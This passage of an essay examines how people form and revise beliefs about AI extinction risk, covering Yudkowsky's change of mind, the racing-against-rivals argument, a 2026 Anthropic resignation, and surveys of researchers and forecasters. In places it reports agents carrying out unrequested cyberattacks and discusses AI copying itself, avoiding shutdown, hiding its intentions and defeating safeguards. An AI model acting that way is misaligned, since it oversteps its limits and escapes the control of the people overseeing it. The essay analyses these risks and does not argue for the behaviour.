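Yudkowsky blames the delay partly on how gradually he changed his mind. Having a fallback made it easier to doubt his old views, because he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, without feeling that everything was lost. But no single revision was large enough to make him think he needed a new plan. Each one left him time to repair the argument, so he could "shift the justification a little" and keep the basic idea. He also says that people stick to plans to avoid wasting effort on constant switching, and that they defend what they have argued in public because being wrong is humiliating.

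This explanation fits 2001 better than 1998. The discovery in 1998 that everyone might die was sudden and enormous, yet he kept his plan then too. The size of the shock may matter less than whether the old plan can pass as an answer to it. He could treat the danger from nanotechnology as a reason to build AI sooner, but he couldn't do the same with the discovery that his own design would have been lethal.

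### Experiments on beliefs and commitments that persist

Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief outlasts the evidence for it. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The experimenters then admitted that the scores were made up. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs. The effect mostly disappeared when the experimenters also described belief perseverance to participants and warned them about it.

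In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave each person two invented case histories. For some people the cases suggested that risk-takers make good firefighters, and for others that they make bad ones. Many still believed what the cases had suggested after learning that they were fictitious. The belief lasted better among those who had written an explanation of why it might be true, because they no longer needed the cases to support it. Yudkowsky had similarly been writing explanations of why AI should come soon since at least 1996.

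Later work supports the basic finding but suggests limits. Cathy McFarland and colleagues repeated the false-score experiment in 2007 and again found perseverance, but it went away when they told people that both the score and the test were worthless. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 experiments on corrected misinformation and found that corrections removed most of its influence but not quite all.

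Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. In 1976 Barry Staw had 240 business students play a manager who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part got the first $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then learned how that part had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a part that did badly gave it about $13 million, roughly $4 million more than the other groups gave.

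The escalation result has proved less reliable. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues reported seven experiments on marketing decisions, with 365 participants, and found little sign of escalation. The evidence is better for the related sunk-cost effect, in which money people can't recover influences what they do next. For the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers asked more than 6,000 people to imagine holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. People who imagined having paid for the ticket were somewhat more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free.

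Small hypothetical decisions don't show how long someone will cling to the main project of their life. Keeping a plan after bad news can be reasonable, because a struggling division may be the one that needs the money.

### Halt, melt and catch fire

Yudkowsky's remedy for the failure of a basic assumption is to stop, suspend every belief that rests on it, and try to rethink them all from scratch. He calls this "halt, melt and catch fire", after an old programmers' joke about an instruction that makes a computer destroy itself. He compares it to what an adult believer has to do after first noticing that God doesn't exist.

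In 2001 the failed assumption was that AI couldn't be dangerous. Several of his other views depended on it, including that any progress towards superintelligence was good, that researchers should publish everything, and that his institute should start coding soon. To apply the remedy, he would have suspended all of these views and asked whether he would adopt each one now, given what he knew. He might have kept some of them, and he would probably have kept his doubts about government regulation, which didn't depend on AI being safe.

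The remedy is hard to apply because it requires knowing which beliefs rest on which. The philosopher Gilbert Harman discussed the perseverance experiments in *Change in View* (1986) and argued that people don't keep track of their original reasons for most of what they believe, and couldn't if they tried. He thought it reasonable to keep a belief until one has a positive reason to doubt it, since it may have gained other support in the meantime. Someone who rebuilt their whole outlook whenever an assumption failed would also get very little done. These are good reasons not to use the remedy often, but they are weaker when a plan might kill everyone, because even a year of rethinking is a small loss by comparison.

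### Is gradual revision a mistake?

Yudkowsky writes that it is "far more efficient to admit one huge mistake" than many little ones. A Bayesian, who adjusts degrees of belief in proportion to the evidence, would reply that evidence often arrives gradually and that people should then change their minds at the same pace.

Suppose that carrying on with a project is worth 8 units more than stopping if all goes well, and 92 units less if the project causes a catastrophe. If the credence in catastrophe is p, the expected value of carrying on is

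8(1 − p) − 92p = 8 − 100p

This is zero when p is 8%, so the plan should change if p is above 8%. Suppose also that three pieces of evidence arrive over several years.

| Credence in catastrophe | Odds | Strength of the latest evidence | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | – | +7 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 5.2 | +3 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2.1 | −2 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 2.25 | −12 |

The third column shows how many times more likely the evidence is if the project is dangerous than if it is safe. The three figures multiply to about 25. A single report of that strength would have taken the person from 1% to 20%, so gradual revision leads to the same credence. It also gives an earlier warning, because the person passes 8% at the second piece of evidence.

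The mistake is to ask each time whether the latest news is enough to overturn the plan, instead of comparing the total credence with 8%. The person was right to continue when the credence rose from 1% to 5%. The next rise, to 10%, is only five points and feels no different. By the time the credence reaches 20%, the plan has survived two pieces of bad news and seems well tested.

Someone who writes down the threshold beforehand, and checks the total against it after every revision, can change their mind as gradually as the evidence requires. This takes far less work than rethinking everything. But it wouldn't have helped Yudkowsky in 1997, because his argument gave the danger from AI no weight and he had no figure to compare with a threshold. Someone in that position needs to rethink everything first.

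A threshold can also move for good reasons. The example assumed that stopping was safe. If someone else would carry on anyway and create a 15% chance of catastrophe, and stopping would still forfeit the 8 units, the threshold rises to 15% + 8% = 23%, so carrying on at a 20% risk is correct. This makes it hard to tell a sound revision from a repair, because both can consist of a new reason to tolerate more risk.

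### "If we delay, less careful rivals will win"

People who build dangerous technologies often say that if they slowed down, less careful rivals would build them first. Yudkowsky admits that he "used to say things like that".

The argument can be sound. Suppose a careful laboratory and a careless one are both close to building a superintelligence, and whichever finishes first decides what happens. The figures below are invented.

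| | Chance that the careful lab wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Careful lab delays, rival races on | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Careful lab delays, rival takes more care | 20% | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| Both slow down | 50% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

If the rival would keep racing regardless, the careful lab reduces the total risk by racing too, even though this doubles the danger from its own work. But if a delay eases the pressure and lowers the rival's risk from 30% to below about 24%, delaying is safer. An agreement to slow down is the safest option in the table, so anyone who uses the argument sincerely should also be trying hard to get one.

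Even when racing is the right choice, it leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe. When Yudkowsky gave up the argument, he saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", and that even the best project available could kill everyone. He concluded that he shouldn't proceed until he knew it was safe. That is too strict as a general rule, because in the second row it makes a catastrophe more likely. But he is right that being more careful than a rival doesn't make a project safe.

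The rivals argument becomes a replacement reason when it takes over from a reason that has failed and nobody checks whether it justifies the same plan. Many of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, for example, had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. When Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned the attempt, he left, but almost nobody else did. Richard Feynman said in a 1981 interview that the German threat had been his reason for joining, and that when Germany was defeated it didn't occur to him to reconsider. Some of his colleagues had found another reason, that the bomb might end the war with Japan and save lives. That may have been a good reason, but Feynman regretted going on without reconsidering.

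One way to test whether someone is racing because of a rival is to ask what they would do if the rival dropped out. Someone racing only for that reason should be relieved and slow down. If they quickly name another rival, competition may not be what keeps them going, although a real race can have more than two competitors.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The rivals argument is now central to a public dispute about the companies building the most advanced AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years in total at Anthropic and OpenAI. In posts quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

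Coxon gave a different explanation for each company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his account, understood the stakes but accepted the risk because of the rivals argument, believing that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before his shares would have vested, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. He thought that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff overestimate how dangerous their rivals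 are, and the case for racing is weaker.

Some of his colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, though he considers the risk from present models low. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan for making a superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men were speaking for themselves.

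People who publicly put the risk that high, under their own names, are neither avoiding the subject nor underestimating the danger to comfort themselves. If they neglect the risk, they do so in their actions. Outsiders can't easily tell Marks's two reasons apart, because a company that wanted only to make money and one that wanted only to beat a reckless rival would both keep building.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI was speeding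 up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and said that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination between companies and then between governments.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said he favoured both binding rules and voluntary steps to slow down. Yet Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Such public statements weaken the claim that nobody else will act responsibly, but only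 if the companies do what they have said.

Critics saw Amodei's response as the old plan with a new justification. He had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The technology blogger paddo replied in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the two agreed only about the danger, because Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and Amodei had ruled out a halt.

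The charge is partly unfair. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company could make the whole industry safer, so that idea didn't replace an earlier reason that failed. He also changed his position on slowing down and explained why, which the younger Yudkowsky didn't do until 2002. But Anthropic has kept to its decision to build despite a large change in the evidence.

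Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends that decision. He denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, but concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which races to lead on safety makes others race towards superintelligence too. Under the invented figures above, the case for racing fails if the careful lab's speed helps make its rival careless.

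Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that last point. This condition is real but weak, because a person can think that safety is possible and also think it unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* recalls that in 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That figure could double without contradicting his belief that safe AI is possible. It would be much easier to hold Anthropic to a stated probability at which it would stop, even if its rivals carried on.

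## Low concern that needs no hidden motive

Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei disagree about what to do, but they all think AI could cause a catastrophe. Many people who know just as much about the technology are far less worried. Some have never heard the arguments for worrying. Others distrust arguments of that kind or think these ones are wrong, and a few may accept the danger but see little point in paying to prevent it. None of these explanations requires hope or fear, and each predicts something that an explanation based on motive does not.

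### People who haven't met the arguments

A person can become an expert on building AI without reading about its long-term dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. Field asked how well they knew several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as staying switched on. This is a basic reason to think an AI could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

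Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the term from their work. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Some people know the idea without the name, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

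If ignorance explains low concern, people should become more worried when they hear the arguments, whether or not they want to. Field tested this by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including an extract from Joy's essay, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The result is weak evidence against ignorance, because few people would change their view of their own field that quickly.

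Someone who simply hasn't read about existential risk should know few of the arguments on either side, while someone looking for comfort will probably have found several reassuring ones. Nobody seems to have checked this.

### Who answers the surveys

A much larger survey suggests that extinction is seldom an AI researcher's main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of answers named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common.

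These answers don't measure how likely the researchers think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who didn't (5% versus 1%).

Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of company and university researchers mentioned extinction. This is weak evidence against financial interest as the main explanation for low concern, which should make company researchers mention extinction less often. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI, and university researchers can be just as attached to the subject.

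People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field answered a survey before a meeting on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Each survey reached a different kind of person. The two surveys of AI researchers included only those who chose to answer an email, about one in ten. Most of Field's safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The organisers of the February meeting invited mostly people who had already decided that existential risk was worth devoting their careers to.

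Selection alone can produce a wide gap between specialists' estimates of a risk and other people's. Suppose 1,000 people study the same evidence without bias and still reach different estimates: 500 say 1%, 300 say 5%, 150 say 20% and 50 say 50%. If everyone who says 20% or more goes to work on the risk, the median among the 200 specialists is 20%, while the median among the other 800 is 1%. If attachment to their work were raising the specialists' estimates, the gap would widen after they chose their careers.

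### Forecasters who heard the arguments

Other people have heard the arguments at length and remain fairly calm. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, specialists in various dangers debated with superforecasters, people who have excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

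| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. They had four months to exchange arguments and could earn money by being persuasive, but few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) remark that this would be puzzling if everyone were methodically weighing the evidence. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. So this explanation applies to high estimates as much as to low ones, and people can look for confirming evidence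 without wanting their view to be true.

The debate may also have been poor. Participants complained that they had to argue in written comments and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists weren't a neutral sample either. Concern about existential risk is common among effective altruists, and 42% of the specialists had attended one of their meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

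The way a question is asked can also lower an estimate. In a related survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A wish for comfort should have affected both groups alike. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and were probably less sensitive to the wording, but the institute hadn't tested that.

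Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

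A habit of expecting slow change would explain the superforecasters' mistake without any motive. But it can't explain all the errors, because both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. People's accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. These results justify trusting the specialists somewhat more about the speed of AI progress, but they are very little evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone.

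### Distrust of abstract arguments

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working with 11 specialists who were worried about AI. They read background material and talked by video as well as in writing. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

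The worried group was willing to rely on long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents.

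Distrust of this kind is reasonable up to a point. Clever people can argue persuasively for false conclusions, and most sciences rely on experiments to catch them. Suppose that one in 100 dramatic claims about the future is true, and that a true claim has a 90% chance of attracting an argument that a careful reader can't fault. In a field where experiments expose mistakes, a false claim might attract such an argument only 1% of the time. In a field without experiments, it might do so 30% of the time. The reader's credence in a claim with a seemingly faultless argument should then be:

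With experiments: odds of 1/99 × 90 ≈ 0.91, or about 48%

Without experiments: odds of 1/99 × 3 ≈ 0.03, or about 3%

A reader can therefore find no mistake in an argument that humanity will go extinct and still be right to think the conclusion unlikely. But a 3% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 240 million lives. Distrust of abstract arguments is a much better reason for a low estimate than for ignoring the subject.

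Several of the sceptics seem to have understood this. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the right policy would be much the same whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 25%. They also expected AI to become powerful. Their median estimate of the chance that it would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%. Over the next thousand years, and counting other terrible outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being, they put the total risk at 30%, against the worried group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

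People who distrust theory should be able to say in advance which demonstration would change their minds, and should change them when they see it. The sceptics could say this in advance, and one of the most informative events for both groups was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The unrequested cyberattacks that Amodei cited in 2026 look like a step in that direction, so a sceptic of this kind should have become at least slightly more worried. Someone protecting a comforting belief would be more likely to ask for another demonstration.

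### Failed predictions of doom

Predictions that the world is about to end have a terrible record. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected it to end on 22 October 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and far fewer died. Someone who knows this history may consider the next prediction unlikely before reading it.

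A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a record of failed prophecies into a rough probability. If something has happened in none of n comparable cases, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next at 1 ÷ (n + 2). That is 1% after 98 failed prophecies and 0.1% after 998.

The result depends heavily on which cases we count as comparable. Miller took his date from the Bible, so we can learn almost nothing about engineered viruses from his mistake. If we count only warnings of extinction from scientists about technologies they were developing themselves, there may be only a handful, and after three failed warnings the rule gives 20%. Neither answer deserves much confidence. The record also can't include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

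Optimistic predictions about technology have often failed too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Someone who doubts warnings because past ones failed should therefore doubt great hopes for technology as well. But someone who wants the benefits is more likely to remember Ehrlich's failed warning than Simon's failed prediction. AI has since come much closer to what Simon described, so a prediction can fail for decades and then start to come true.

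### Objections to the arguments themselves

Many people have specific objections to the case for worrying about AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out three that often appear in the press, and find all of them unconvincing. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development.)

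Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. They argue that it encourages investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. In September 2024, for example, California's governor signed laws about faked images and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-off. But this objection is about where attention should go, not how likely extinction is. A researcher who accepts it might put the risk at 5% and still avoid the subject in public, without finding it painful to think about.

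Others argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, malice or weak regulation. They say we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to study superintelligence separately. The reply is that we may need to study the extreme cases to find out which failings matter most. And if every accident counts as a human failing, advice to reduce human failings is not very informative.

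A more direct objection is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice is "don't build one". If someone did, people could still keep it away from weapons, control the electricity and chips it needs, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could copy itself, break into networks and talk people into helping it, so these later chances may be worth little. The best chance to stop it comes before anyone builds it, but developers may not recognise the danger in time, and rivals may not agree to stop, just as no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

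This reply assumes an AI vastly more capable than people, which is part of what the sceptics doubt. The two sides also differ on whether safeguards would fail separately or together. Suppose there are five safeguards, each with a 70% chance of stopping a disaster. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. If there is also a 5% chance of something that defeats all of them at once, such as an AI that successfully hides its intentions, the total risk rises to about 5.2%. Someone who sincerely relies on the safeguards should become more worried whenever one of them fails, while someone with a hidden motive would be more inclined to name a new safeguard.

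In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find where the arguments diverged. When two conclusions contradicted each other, on average 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values.

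The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good systems to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that keeps changing itself, and that humanity wouldn't get a second chance. If LeCun is right about how the technology will develop, his low concern follows without wishful thinking. However, Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons people gave, and make no claim about their motives for giving them.

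### Accepting the risk and spending now

Accepting a risk of extinction may even make people less willing to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) starts from the fact that a benefit in fifty years is worth less today if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. The discount rate is the rate at which people mark down later benefits, so a higher rate means more impatience.

In their model, each year a person has a chance m of dying and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. Someone who is completely selfish and has no other reason to prefer the present multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by (1 − m)<sup>t</sup>(1 − M)<sup>t</sup>, so a given chance of either danger makes them equally impatient. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can disregard m if the population is stable, because children replace the people who die. Extinction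 would leave no descendants, so they still multiply by (1 − M)<sup>t</sup>.

Suppose a project costs £50 now and will produce £100 of benefits in fifty years. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, those benefits are worth about £95 today and the project is worthwhile. If the risk is 2% a year, they are worth about £36 and it isn't. A society that accepts the higher figure would rationally invest less in its future, and Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes investing less in its own survival.

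Whether humanity should invest less in survival when the danger is greater depends on what the money would achieve. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 100 years, and at 5% about 20. Removing one percentage point of risk for a single year saves about one expected year at the lower risk and a fifth of a year at the higher. But a measure that ended the danger and let humanity last 1,000 years on average would add about 900 years at the lower risk and 980 at the higher, so prevention would be more valuable when the danger was greater. Growiec and Prettner allow for this, saying that people might support a measure they were convinced would work.

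The paper is purely theoretical, and the effect is probably small for most people. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, which is about 0.07% a year. Economists often use discount rates of around 5% a year, so adding this risk would raise the rate only to about 5.07%. Even Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would add only a little over one percentage point. Extinction risk could make someone much less patient if they expect extinction within a few years, but few people expect that.

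An impatient person of this kind would openly give a high estimate of the risk and see less point in saving for old age, whereas someone in denial would give a low estimate and keep paying into a pension.

### Which explanations compete with a motive

Growiec and Prettner's explanation is the hardest to combine with wishful thinking, because it works only to the extent that people believe in the danger, and wishful thinking weakens that belief. If someone has a low estimate of the risk, we can largely rule out this kind of impatience, which isn't a form of neglect anyway.

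Complete ignorance can explain low concern without flinching, because a person who has never come across the idea of extinction has nothing to flinch from. Partial ignorance doesn't rule out flinching, because flinching can cause it. A researcher who stops reading every article about extinction after the first paragraph could truthfully have told Field that they didn't know what instrumental convergence was.

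People who distrust theory or have specific objections can easily also have a motive for low concern. Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and the poor record of past prophecies is very useful for making one. Koçak and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was over forecasts and claims about causes, where the evidence is also most open to interpretation and a wish can most easily influence judgment. Suppose that someone's objections, fairly weighed, would justify an estimate of 1%, but they say 0.01%. The objections are real and may be correct, but a wish could still explain the gap between the two estimates.

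The more of the gap between AI researchers and risk specialists that comes from selection, reading and method, the less hope or fear is needed to explain it. We can't yet say how much of the gap that leaves, because none of these surveys measured, for the same people, what they had read, how they treat abstract arguments and what they hoped for.

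## Whether a motive counts against a belief

Even if we knew that someone's hopes had lowered their estimate of an existential risk, we couldn't conclude that the risk is larger than they think. But we might have good reason to give their opinion less weight. How much less depends on how strongly their hopes influenced them, and on whether we can check their reasons ourselves or are relying on their judgement.

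### The debunking argument

To debunk a belief, as philosophers use the word, is to discredit it by explaining how it arose. Suppose that Clara, an AI researcher, thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. A critic might argue:

1. Clara wants the risk to be small.
2. Wanting this would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore, her belief is not good evidence that the risk is small.

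The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), describes the general form of a debunking argument. If a belief comes from a process that doesn't track the truth, a person who learns this is no longer justified in holding it. One of his examples is a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much.

The first premise is true of nearly everyone. Evan Hubinger, who is openly worried about extinction, presumably wants the risk to be small as much as Clara does. A wish they share can't explain why they disagree. The critic needs a more specific wish, such as Clara's hope that her company's shares will rise, or some reason to think that the shared wish affects her more.

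The second premise is harder to establish. Kahane points out that every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. If Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. To debunk a belief completely, a critic must show that the evidence played no real part in it. Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might only have prompted Marx to look for reasons, and he might have found good ones. Clara may likewise have started reading about AI safety in search of reassurance and found a sound objection.

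Wishes rarely have the complete control over belief that the second premise requires. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments with shocks and losses, people still recognised about 70% of the threatening patterns. A more realistic premise is that Clara's wish made her belief more likely than the evidence alone would have. The conclusion must then also be weaker, because her belief still provides some evidence. Even this premise is hard to prove about a particular person, since an earlier belief can have the same effect as a wish.

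### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false merely from how it arose. The writer C. S. Lewis mocked it in 1941 by inventing Ezekiel Bulver, who assumes his opponents are wrong and goes straight to explaining why they are so silly.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If she had taken it at the expense of her campaign funds, we might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right.

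Klement distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce mostly false beliefs. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but still right about half the time. We could infer from a belief's origin that it was false only if it was formed in an anti-reliable way, such as by a teenager determined to disagree about everything with parents who are usually right. Klement sees little reason to think wishful thinking is anti-reliable.

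Someone who believes they will win the lottery because they want to is almost certainly wrong, but we knew that from the odds before we heard about the wish. Similarly, when we discover Clara's motive, we should move back towards, but not past, the credence we would have had if she had never spoken.

Yudkowsky took a similar view in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The chemist August Kekulé is said to have first seen the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the original cause of a belief from the support it has now. He adds that people change their minds less often than they think, so anyone who stops trusting a source should doubt everything they learned from it, but not just believe the opposite. He warns against trying to settle a technical question by psychoanalysing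 the people involved.

### How much a motivated expert's word is worth

Suppose that an impartial expert calls a technology safe 80% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it is dangerous. An expert who wants it to be safe calls it safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the expert says "safe" about a safe technology than about a dangerous one. The last column shows the listener's credence that the technology is safe after hearing the expert say so, starting from 50%.

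| Expert | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Listener's credence that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Motivated | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Always reassuring | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A motivated expert's reassurance is weaker evidence of safety than an impartial expert's, but it is still evidence. Even an expert who always says "safe" leaves the listener's credence in safety at 50%. A reassurance would lower that credence only if the expert said "safe" more often about dangerous technologies than about safe ones, like a company that reassures the public only after an accident.

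The motivated expert warns people less often than the impartial expert, but a warning from either is equally strong evidence of danger, so the listener has no reason to discount the motivated expert's. The motivated expert says "dangerous" 40% of the time when the technology is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, which makes the warning four times as likely when the technology is dangerous. The impartial expert's figures are 80% and 20%, which give the same ratio.

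We can calculate similar ratios from the average accuracy in the first four of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. Participants reported a safe pattern 78.1% of the time when the pattern was safe and 30.2% of the time when it was threatening, a ratio of about 2.6. They reported a threatening pattern 69.8% of the time when it was threatening and 21.9% of the time when it was safe, a ratio of about 3.2. Both reports were informative, and the unwelcome reports of a threat were somewhat more so. Opinions about extinction, where the evidence is vaguer, may be much less informative.

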